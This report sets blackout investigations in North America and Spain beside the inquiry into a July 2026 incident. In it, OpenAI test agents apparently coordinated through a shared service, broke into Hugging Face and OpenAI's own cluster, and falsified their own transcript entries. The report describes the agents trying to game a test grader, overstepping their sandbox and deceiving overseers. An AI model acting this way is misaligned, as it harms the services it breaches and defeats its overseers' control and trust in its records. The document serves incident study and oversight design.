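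EPRI proposes making recording a legal duty. Binding standards would specify what starts a recorder, how finely it measures, how long it runs and how long owners keep the data. They would also prevent a recorder from overwriting the start of a long disturbance with its end. This would address the unexplained trips more directly than better data exchange would, because the owners involved had no recordings to share. Accurate timing across many kinds of sensor also needs more work, and ENTSO-E (2026) listed it among the research priorities in a technical report on detecting instability.

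Spain acted first on voltage. On 12 June 2025, before any of the main reports appeared, it changed its rules to let renewable plants help control voltage, Strategic Energy reports. In March 2026 Red Eléctrica said that many of the panel's recommendations were already in place or under way in Spain. It promised to carry out any others that proved feasible and depended on the company alone. That promise does not cover recorders at power plants, which belong to the plants' owners.

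CNMC has since turned to the conduct of individual companies. In October 2026 it criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination of the recovery and warned that no one had ever fully tested the restoration process (González, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, 2026). By 3 December it had calculated its first proposed fines, for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000 (Qué!, *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón*, 2026). It opened only three cases as "very serious", including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia (El Español, *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón*, 2026). CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026).

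## How was the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents investigated?

Unlike the blackouts in North America and Spain, the July 2026 break-in never had a joint investigation. OpenAI and Hugging Face each reconstructed it mainly from the records they could access themselves. OpenAI also invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved. Although OpenAI ran all the agents, several companies held the evidence, and OpenAI did not recognise the agents as its own until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out. The outside researchers eventually received nearly all the relevant transcripts, but they still had to estimate when each action took place, allow for entries that agents had falsified, and rely on an AI model that had taken part in the attack.

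### Who held the evidence

OpenAI was using a set of test tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It meant to keep the agents apart, but they exchanged messages through a shared internal service. METR counted about 1,200 agents that took part, of which about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

During the break-in, the agents worked from an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud hosting company, and stored files in a user's account at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had entered four accounts on four outside services, and that it was notifying the services' owners. Willison (2026) notes in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog, which makes the software behind the shared internal service, published its own account of the flaws it had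 examined with OpenAI.

| Organisation | Part in the incident | Evidence | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Built and ran the agents | Transcripts, the agents' messages, security alerts | Its own investigation, with the security firm CrowdStrike |
| Hugging Face | Target of the break-in | Logs of its own platform, and agent logs from the application on Modal | Its own reconstruction, with outside forensic specialists |
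| Modal | Hosted the application that agents used as a base | Presumably records of its customer's use | Confirmed that its own platform was not compromised |
| Organization 1 | Hosted the account where agents stored files | The stored files, which OpenAI preserved | OpenAI found no sign of harm beyond the account |
| JFrog | Made the software of the shared service | Knowledge of the software, though OpenAI ran this copy | Reproduced the flaws with OpenAI and tested fixes |

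Hugging Face published a detailed timeline in late July, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length. Hugging Face's staff recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. They retrieved agent logs from the Modal application while stopping the attack, and matched them with Hugging Face's own logs. Much of the timeline therefore relies on records from a computer that neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI ran.

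The logs were hard to search because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. A plain search found only a quarter of the stolen credentials that the team identified after decoding the traffic, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT company noze.

These records showed what the agents did, but did not clearly show why. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's first statement gave the same explanation. METR could read the agents' reasoning and found a different main motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected the program that marked the test to reject answers obtained by cheating. Most joined the attack hoping to learn how that program worked.

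The evidence for this comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI model judged that about 60 were motivated mainly by the marking program and about 30 by the search for solutions or other agents' records. These proportions are rough, because METR did not have time to check the labels closely and the two motives were often hard to separate. Still, the agents' reasoning is evidence Hugging Face could not have had. Hugging Face's timeline also describes the attacker as a single agent, whereas METR found hundreds. Similarly, Birch in the invented case could count requests without knowing who had sent them.

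### A week to connect two investigations

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents had left signs at OpenAI well before the break-in. The table combines the main dates from both companies.

| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team notices an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet | |
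| 27 June | A security alert leads to the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop | |
| 5 July | After an outage, an alert leads to a wider investigation, and OpenAI starts repairs | |
| 7 July | Tests of attacking skill resume | |
| 11–13 July | The agents' attack goes unnoticed | Agents break in. Staff detect the attack and cut off access on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announces an attack by unknown AI agents |
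| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity leads staff to stop the tests | |
| 20 July | Staff link their own case to the break-in | Staff confirm that the two cases share evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |

Some of the delay arose because knowledge was split between teams inside OpenAI. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), although another team had seen the board in May. The repairs cleared the old messages, but agents set up a new board within two days of the tests resuming.

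Hugging Face had trouble combining its own evidence too. OpenAI dates the first leak of data from Hugging Face's servers to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Saturday. The last agent action that Hugging Face recorded came almost 58 hours later, after its staff had cut off access. noze reports that several of the company's security tools raised alerts in the meantime, but that nobody connected them or gave them high enough priority. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

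The week from 13 to 20 July is the clearest cost of keeping the records apart. The two companies were in contact the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim. (A timeline that Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, compiled from a talk by OpenAI puts this contact under 16 July.)

The companies connected their cases almost by accident. While investigating the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files from Organization 1. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's internal service. Those two details would have been enough to connect the cases if the companies had shared them earlier. If Hugging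 Face already had the network name by 16 July, asking OpenAI about it directly might have saved four days.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's tests continued. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster. They might not have got that far if OpenAI had stopped the tests when Hugging Face cut off access.

The separation of records was only partly to blame, because OpenAI's own transcripts contained reasoning in which agents explicitly discussed attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI says the safeguards it uses for its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, but it had not applied them to these tests. It also concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

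### Six days on OpenAI's premises

METR and Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first, from 29 to 31 July, but invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report, which they had not seen in advance.

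OpenAI set the period to be studied, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour

The first six questions resembled ones that METR had published earlier as a model for such inquiries. OpenAI requested the seventh. METR answered that the test had contributed, because many of its tasks were impossible and this led agents to look for ways to cheat.

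The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they requested data and OpenAI supplied copies. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained, among other things, how the company had selected the data.

METR took no payment, following its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. For example, it withheld details of how it had trained the main model. It also limited direct quotations from agents' reasoning to 30. METR's private version had more than 100, and METR paraphrased some of those it couldn't quote. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report marks it.

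### How independent was it?

Most of what is publicly known about this incident comes from organisations with interests to defend, and EPRI's principle is that such organisations should not lead an inquiry. OpenAI investigated its own agents and retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers. Hugging Face, the victim, published its own timeline, and noze pointed out at the time that no outside forensic analysis had yet confirmed it.

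In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) objects that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt its researchers gave the agents, and calls the report notably less technical than Hugging Face's. METR partly fills this gap, reporting that the instructions told agents to use one specific flaw in the target software and warned that other methods would fail the test. Readers still cannot check the exact wording, which could matter if a small change in the instructions made agents more or less likely to cheat.

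METR itself gives a reason to doubt its independence. It admits that its need for good relations with AI companies influenced its decisions on drafting, editing and redaction, as did its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It still stands by its substantive claims. It also says that OpenAI was very forthcoming and set a good precedent by bringing in outsiders while OpenAI's own investigation was still going on.

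The inquiry partly supports that reply. When METR reported gaps in the data it had received, OpenAI supplied more, which led to findings unfavorable to the company. The limits on scope are a bigger problem than the redactions. METR did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the security breach extended, how OpenAI had handled the warnings, or whether its planned remedies would work. Such questions were central to the 2003 blackout inquiry, where outsiders answered them about FirstEnergy. For the July break-in, OpenAI wrote the main published account of why the warnings failed and drew up its own corrective actions.

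### Measuring what was missing

Investigators who rely on records supplied by a company have to check whether the company left anything out, even by mistake. METR had an unusually good way to check the transcripts, because it also had a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. Each message must have had a writer, so the researchers could pick messages at random and search the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. The share of messages they could trace showed how complete the transcripts were.

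By the second visit, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. In a sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR found the writers of only three of these in the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. With a sample of only 15, if three are traced, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some matches that the search had missed, the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

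METR had asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI had preferred to continue with the existing set because assembling more would take considerable time. Once both sides knew how much was missing, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple text search for agents that had used the board. METR already had some of these, so the total came to about 1,300.

The additional transcripts changed the findings as well as the count. The researchers did not learn until the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was part of the name of one of the main coordinating agents.

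METR then took a new sample of 100 messages. It traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to an agent but not to a specific action. Most of the six came from periods missing from the transcripts, because the transcript ended too early or a computer had reset and lost its recent history. One agent's reasoning mentioned messages under its own name that it did not remember sending.

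METR concludes that its transcripts include the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board, and a bit over 90% of the activity itself. The first figure is a fair best estimate, but it isn't certain, because one failure in a sample of 100 is also compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%.

The method would also have missed any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, because OpenAI found the transcripts by searching for use of the board and METR tested them with messages from the same board. METR found some communication through other channels and judged it a small minority. A joint inquiry could have run the same test with Hugging Face's records, by drawing 100 of the 17,600 actions that the company recovered and looking for each one in OpenAI's transcripts.

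METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI switched to a new copy of the shared service and the earlier messages disappeared from it. OpenAI says it preserved the old storage. For the period between 26 June and 6 July, METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that METR was missing no critical steps.

### Estimating the time of each action

The transcripts recorded an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. Many runs lasted for days, so the researchers could not tell from the transcripts alone which agent had done something first.

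They used moments when an agent happened to see a clock. An agent might ask its computer for the date and time, or receive a reply from a website with the current time attached. Many of these readings existed only because agents had reached the internet when they were not supposed to. The researchers then assumed that an agent worked at a steady pace between two readings. If entry k₁ in a transcript shows time t₁ and entry k₂ shows time t₂, the estimated time of an entry k between them is

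t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − k₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

Suppose entry 200 shows 10:00:00 and entry 260 shows 10:10:00. Entry 215 is a quarter of the way between them, so its estimated time is 10:02:30. But if the agent spent the first eight minutes waiting for a single command to finish, then took the other 59 steps at an even pace, entry 215 would date from about 10:08:28, six minutes later than estimated.

To measure such errors, the researchers hid one known clock reading at a time and estimated it from the others, repeating this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of errors were under about a minute, and 99.8% were under five minutes. The worst was about nine hours. These figures probably understate the method's errors, because clock readings tend to cluster, so a hidden reading usually had others close by. Errors are likely to be larger in long stretches without clock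 readings and near the start or end of a transcript.

OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions as an outside check. The times were right to within a few seconds for ten actions where an agent had seen a clock, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes for ten actions in between. Exact times therefore existed for at least some actions, and the difficulty was retrieving them on a large scale.

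The method resembles the daisy chaining used in 2003, but its task is harder because an agent's pace can change with every action, whereas one correction could fix all the records timed by a substation clock.

For the broad course of events these errors hardly matter, because the main steps were hours apart. METR dates the discovery of working Hugging Face credentials to about 09:40 UTC on 10 July, and OpenAI's report puts the same discovery at 09:41. (The match is not fully independent evidence, since METR took some technical details from the companies' own timelines.)

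Each estimated time could be off by up to a minute, so the order of actions less than two minutes apart is uncertain. According to noze, Hugging Face recorded 7,677 actions on 11 July, an average of more than ten every two minutes. Investigators can sometimes work out the order from the content, because an answer has to come after its question, but many actions had no such link.

The published timelines also disagree by hours in places. OpenAI dates the first message on the new board to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while METR puts it at about 23:00. This is probably because OpenAI counted the first test entry an agent made and METR counted the first request for help. The word "tripped" was similarly ambiguous when applied to generators in the 2003 blackout.

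The companies' timelines also differ on when agents first ran commands on the Modal application. Hugging Face's timeline, as noze summarises it, puts this at 04:01 UTC on 9 July, but OpenAI's puts it at 08:30. The reason is unclear, though the companies may have counted different events or had different records. Joint investigators would have had to find out why the times differed before publishing a timeline.

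### Entries that agents had falsified

Some of OpenAI's agents altered their own records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an entry misstated what the agent's computer had done. Grid investigators deal with recorders that fail or run on the wrong time, but not with protective relays that deliberately falsify records.

All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, in which a harmless command appeared with a result it could not have produced. The agents did this because they believed that the program grading them would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to hide anything from people.

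The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the AI model that searched the transcripts missed some falsified entries that the researchers knew about from other evidence. METR also cannot rule out more skilful falsification that would be hard to detect. It considers this unlikely, because agents moving from crude tests to perfect concealment should have left some cases in between, and METR found none. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker for the missing parts of the transcripts, which nobody could check.

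The agents' reasoning was a useful check on their recorded actions. METR found no sign that agents had tampered with the reasoning, and they often wrote openly in it about what they were trying to falsify. Reasoning may be a less useful check in future incidents, since an agent that expected someone to read it would have reason to be more careful about what it wrote.

Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, they had gained enough control over the shared service to edit or delete messages. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages earlier, and thinks it unlikely that they materially changed what OpenAI copied, but it had no transcripts from after 13 July to check.

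Records held by another company protect against falsified transcripts better than any of these arguments, because an agent that changes its own transcript does not change Hugging Face's log of incoming requests. The 2003 inquiry's rule about independent sources matters more when transcripts are falsified.

### An analyst that had taken part

No team could have read this material unaided. AI models process text in word fragments called tokens, and a million tokens is about 750,000 words of ordinary English, or 50 hours of reading. Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read.

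All the investigators used AI models. Hugging Face says it used them to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events in hours, rather than the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Hugging Face could run this model on its own computers, so it didn't have to send the stolen credentials to another company. METR ran into similar filters at OpenAI, and OpenAI turned them off for the inquiry. An investigator without such an exemption could lose the first days after an incident looking for a model that can be used to analyze the evidence.

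METR analysed the transcripts using GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on. The model went through every transcript twelve times, each time looking for a different kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could, but they didn't have time to read much of the output from several of the searches.

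The model made mistakes that took a while to notice. It left out a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries. The researchers found them in follow-up work, then searched specifically for tampering and found many more. The model evidently did better when they told it exactly what to look for.

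It also adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about too readily. One agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second copy of the model to review the case. The second copy suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

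METR did not catch the model lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie. The model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and reading about that activity could have encouraged the model to cover for them. METR warns that the anecdotes in its report may make the agents look more honest, or more capable and better organised, than they were.

These doubts matter less for the message tracing, which the model also did, because a person can check a claimed match against the transcript, and a missed match would only make the data seem less complete than it was. Judgements about motives and honesty can't be checked so simply. For those, a second opinion from another developer's model would be more useful than one from a copy of the same model, which is likely to share its biases. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 shows that an uninvolved model could do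 at least part of such work.

METR believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors made by the model used in the inquiry, but that the inquiry could not have been completed in six days without that model. The researchers could not run further tests on the main model behind the attack to check their reading of its behaviour, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

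## How can investigators test whether a proposed cause is the real one?

Investigators can test a proposed cause by recreating the failure, removing that cause and seeing whether the failure still happens. Grid engineers do this with computer simulations. Their simulation of the 2003 blackout showed that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have prevented it. The method works only if the simulation can reproduce the original failure, and in 1996 the standard model of the western grid did not. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is to run them again many times and count how often they misbehave. Outside investigators of the July 2026 break-in could not rerun the AI model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it.

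### What a timeline leaves open

A correct timeline rules out any cause that came after its supposed effect, but it can leave several candidates. In the invented case of Birch's file store, three things happened before the store stopped altogether: Cobalt's copying, Aster's repeated requests and Birch's decision not to limit each customer. Suppose the store starts refusing requests above 1,000 a second and stops altogether above 2,000. Cobalt's agent sends 1,300 a second, and Aster's agent adds 900 once the store has refused it.

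| Change to the events | Requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,200 | The store stops |
| Cobalt's agent does not copy the archive | Few, because the store never refuses Aster's agent | The store runs normally |
| Aster's agent pauses between attempts | About 1,300 | The store refuses some requests but keeps running |
| Birch limits each customer to 400 | At most 800 from the two agents | The store keeps running |

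Any one of these changes prevents the stop, so all three conditions were necessary. Which company should have acted differently is a separate question that depends on what each could have foreseen.

Removing one cause at a time can also mislead. If each agent had independently sent 2,100 requests a second, removing either one would not have kept the store from stopping, so neither would seem to matter. Investigators would have to remove both together to see their effect. Ten candidate causes can be combined in 1,023 ways, so a thorough test needs a model that runs quickly.

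### Fitting a model to a blackout

When engineers plan a grid, they enter the demand and generation at every substation, and a power-flow program calculates the voltages and the flow on each line. After a blackout, Cummings explains, investigators work partly backwards from recordings of some voltages and flows, adjusting the loads in the model until its results come close to those recordings. All the readings they use must come from nearly the same moment. They then repeat the work for later moments to follow the disturbance.

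Suppose a city gets its power over two lines, and line A has twice the impedance of line B, so line A carries a third of the total. An engineer guesses that the city was using 600 MW, which puts 200 MW on line A in the model. A recording from line A shows 230 MW, so the engineer raises the city's demand to 690 MW. The model now puts 460 MW on line B, and a recording from that line shows 455 MW. This match is good evidence for the model because the engineer did not use line B's recording to adjust the model.

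The engineer can then remove line B from the model. All 690 MW moves to line A, which can carry only 500 MW and fails as well. If the city had first cut its demand by 190 MW, line A would have held.

In 2003 this method worked for the hour before 16:10, during which the grid settled after each loss. For the fast phase, the Task Force's modellers used a dynamic simulation that started from conditions at 16:05:50 and advanced in 240 steps per second. It included relays, generators and the automatic schemes that disconnect customers. When the results differed too much from the recordings, the modellers checked whether an event's recorded time was wrong, or whether a seemingly minor event was important.

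By the final report in April 2004, the model matched the recordings closely up to 16:10:40. The Task Force called its explanations of later events its best hypotheses and warned that full proof might never be possible. Electricity Forum's *In Big Blackout, Hindsight Is Not 20/20* noted that the report did not establish how a local problem became a catastrophe.

A model of the whole grid can also reconcile accounts that seem to contradict each other. Cummings describes heavily loaded lines in 2003 that drew in reactive power from both ends. Control room staff at each end of such a line see reactive power flowing out towards their neighbour and may conclude that they are holding up the neighbour's voltage. Both readings are correct, but the line is consuming the reactive power.

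Grid companies maintain such models before anything fails. On the eastern grid, regional coordinators supply data for shared databases of power flows and of how equipment behaves during disturbances. ERAG, the group that assesses that grid's reliability, describes this process in its *MMWG Procedural Manual* (2026).

### How much demand had to be cut in 2003?

The Task Force focused on Sammis–Star, the line whose loss set off the wide cascade. Its load had grown as smaller lines nearby failed. The last of these, Dale–West Canton, carried 160% to 180% of its normal rating for about 20 minutes, then sagged into a tree at 16:05:55. Sammis–Star disconnected two seconds later. The investigators reran the model with less demand around Cleveland and Akron.

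| Source | Deadline for the cut | Demand cut | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force | 15:41:35, when Star–South Canton failed | 500 MW | Voltage at the Star substation rises from 91.7% to 95.6% of normal, and Sammis–Star stays connected |
| Task Force | 16:05:57, when Sammis–Star failed | 1,500 MW | Voltage at Star rises from 90.8% to 95.9%, and the current on Sammis–Star falls from 120% to 101% of its rating |
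| Cummings | 16:10, when the grid became unstable | About 2,000 MW | The cascade stops |

The relay on Sammis–Star acted on the ratio of voltage to current, treating low values as a short circuit. The 1,500 MW cut would have helped by moving the ratio away from those values. It would have multiplied the voltage by 1.056 and the current by 0.842, raising the ratio by about 25%.

Cummings's figure is probably higher because it applies to a later deadline, when more lines had failed. The Task Force concluded that cutting demand could no longer avert the cascade once Sammis–Star was lost. But it also wrote that an automatic scheme in northeast Ohio, had one existed, might have relieved the overloads as late as 16:09. Both accounts can be right if Cummings gives the cut the grid needed and the Task Force was considering what people and equipment could have done in those four minutes.

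The Task Force was not entirely consistent about the earlier deadline either. In one passage it estimated that a cut of 1,500 to 2,500 MW was needed by about 15:46 and that it might already have been too late. In another it concluded that cutting 1,500 MW would have been enough until 16:05:57.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, investigators said FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. The simulation supports the claim that this disconnection would have worked, but it does not show that staff could have carried it out in time. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for it, and staff could open few customer-load breakers remotely.

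The model also did not include trees, which can short-circuit a line even when its load is below its emergency rating. A cut of 500 MW would have lowered the load on Star–South Canton only from 91% to 87% of that rating, and the same line had already short-circuited that afternoon at less than 55%. The Task Force therefore could not say whether the cut would have saved the line.

The investigators also used calculations to rule out causes. They calculated how much of the power on the overloaded Ohio lines came from long-distance sales and found that it made little difference. The Star–South Canton line was mainly carrying power for local customers. Dagle lists heavy long-distance transfers among the things that did not cause the blackout.

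### The model that failed in 1996

On 10 August 1996 the western grid broke apart in a blackout that affected more than seven million people. Recorders showed power on the lines between the Pacific Northwest and California swinging about once every four seconds, and the swings grew until the grid split. When engineers simulated the same events with the standard model, the swings died out.

Engineers use the damping ratio, ζ, to measure how fast swings die out. Each swing is exp(−2πζ/√(1−ζ²)) times the size of the one before. Dagle's figures for that afternoon include a damping ratio of 7.0% and, as the grid weakened, 1.2%. At 7.0%, each swing is 64% as large as the last, and the swings halve in size in about six seconds. At 1.2%, each is 93% as large, and halving takes about 35 seconds. If the ratio falls below zero, the swings grow.

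This model showed no breakup even with every failure included, so removing events one at a time would have appeared to change nothing. Investigators therefore have to reproduce the failure before they test its causes.

In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999), the engineers Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt describe making several additions to the model and changes to its data before the simulation came close to the recordings. Dagle mentions that generators near the trouble responded less than earlier planning studies had assumed. The western reliability council then required performance tests of power stations, with updates every five years, and used the results to check its models, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015).

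A model adjusted to fit one event can still be wrong, because two errors can cancel out. Engineers can reduce this risk by testing the adjusted model on a different event. NASPI recommends synchronised measurements for such checks and reports that inaccurate models contributed to several North American outages.

Inverters have made accurate grid models harder to build. Cummings writes that conventional simulations include very little of how inverters behave during a disturbance. That behaviour depends on control software as well as the physics of the grid, so engineers need an accurate model of the software.

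### Running an agent again

No equations predict what an AI agent will do in a new situation, so investigators have to run it and see. A faithful re-run needs:

- the same version of the model, with the same settings
- the same instructions and the same budget of time or computing
- the same tools, and a copy of the computers and outside services as they were
- the other agents that it dealt with

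The last two are difficult to provide. Investigators could not attack the real Hugging Face again, so they would need a replica with the original weaknesses. The July 2026 tests also involved tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. A simpler method is to give the model a transcript up to an important moment, such as an agent's discovery of the message board, and let it continue from there many times. The results are only as reliable as the transcript, which may have gaps or falsified entries.

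The same starting point can lead to different actions. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different choice can change the rest of the run, and so can a short delay in another agent's message. Repeated runs therefore produce a frequency, such as 12 attacks in 100 runs.

Suppose investigators remove a suspected cause and see no attack in n independent runs. If each run has a chance p of an attack, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

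| Runs without an attack | 95% upper bound on the chance of an attack | Attackers to expect among 10,000 agents at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 1,400 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Three hundred runs without a failure would be weak evidence that a test as large as OpenAI's would also avoid one, especially since a single agent started the main message board.

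The formula also assumes that the runs do not influence one another. METR found that over 90% of 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack. But these agents could read the same messages, so they provide much less evidence than 533 independent runs would.

To show that something caused a behaviour, investigators need to know how often the behaviour occurs with it and without it. If 40 of 100 agents attack when they have a message board and 5 of 100 attack without one, the difference is 35 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25 to 45. If no agent attacks in either set, the re-run, like the 1996 simulation, has failed to reproduce the incident.

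Investigators should also decide in advance which changes to test. If they try enough small changes to the instructions, they may well find one that stops the behaviour, but this would not show why it started.

### Possible causes of the July 2026 attack

METR's report suggests several causes that a re-run could test.

| Possible cause | Change to make in a re-run | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
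| Impossible tasks | Use only tasks that agents can solve | Agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which made up an estimated 30–40% of the test |
| A shared software service | Give each agent a separate copy | Most messages went through this service, but agents also shared files elsewhere |
| The belief that a program would check transcripts for cheating | Tell agents how the scoring works | Agents often gave this as their reason for tampering |
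| Training to cooperate with other agents | Use a model trained without it | One OpenAI researcher mentioned such training, but METR could not investigate its effect |
| Filters against hacking switched off | Switch them on | METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the actions |

OpenAI ran one test by accident when its repairs erased the agents' message board. Agents soon started new boards, and METR found that the agent behind the main board did not know about another started about five hours earlier. At least two agents had therefore independently found a way to communicate without the old messages, which is good evidence that erasing a board does not remove the cause.

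### The model that outsiders could not run

Shortly before its own inquiry began, METR called on AI companies to log incidents of this kind and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. It wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR asked that investigators be able to:

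- run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- use complete transcripts or the original test environments
- interview staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to find out how often similar incidents had happened in training
- for more thorough work, test models trained without certain parts of the data

Investigators can check whether certain training data contributed to a failure by testing a model trained without it, much as they can remove a line from a simulated power grid. If agents stopped taking orders from one another once developers left out the training on cooperation, that training would probably be part of the cause.

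METR obtained transcripts and interviews from OpenAI, but it could not run the research model that ran most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR could therefore report the reasons agents gave for attacking, but could not test what made the model inclined to act on them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other 5% or so, was available, but results from one model may not hold for another.

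The research model's agents had broken out of an environment meant to contain them, which is an obvious reason to keep the model switched off. Investigators could run it against a replica of the target on computers with no outside connection. That would still carry some risk, so it is reasonable to wait until the computers are secure. But while nobody can run the model, OpenAI cannot test its remedies on it either. OpenAI says it encrypted the model, which suggests that it could restore access.

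Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as the training details that OpenAI removed from METR's report. They can do so while still giving investigators access to the evidence. OpenAI let METR read unredacted transcripts but limited what it could publish, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all provided their most capable internal models for a METR report in May 2026.

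Cost and delay are more practical objections. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Retraining a large model without part of its data would probably be the most expensive step. Researchers could try smaller models first, though these might behave differently.

Companies might also stop inviting outsiders if their inquiries became too demanding, a concern METR shares. But this weakness comes from relying on invitations and would apply to any inquiry that might embarrass the company.

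### Checks that can replace physical laws

Grid engineers can detect a false reading because power has to balance along a line. No such law limits what an agent's transcript can contain, but investigators have some other ways to check it.

Because ordinary software is often predictable, investigators could rerun recorded commands in a copy of the agent's computer and look for results that don't match the record. In one transcript that METR examined, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST" and came back immediately. Rerunning would not work for commands whose results change over time, such as a request to a live website.

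The events in a proposed explanation also have to be consistent with each other. For example, an agent can't use a password before someone has found it, and its requests to another company should appear in that company's log.

Investigators can check whether transcripts are complete by comparing totals, much like checking the balance of power on a line. If a developer counts the text that its servers process for each model, the transcripts should add up to about the same amount. A large shortfall would mean that some were missing or incomplete.

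Investigators who can run the original model can also check whether a transcript was altered, by feeding it back into the model and calculating how likely the model was to produce each recorded word. Words that someone added or changed later would often look unlikely. This check requires the exact version of the model, so nobody can check most of the July transcripts this way while the research model stays deactivated.

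## What records and clocks would an inquiry into many companies' agents need?

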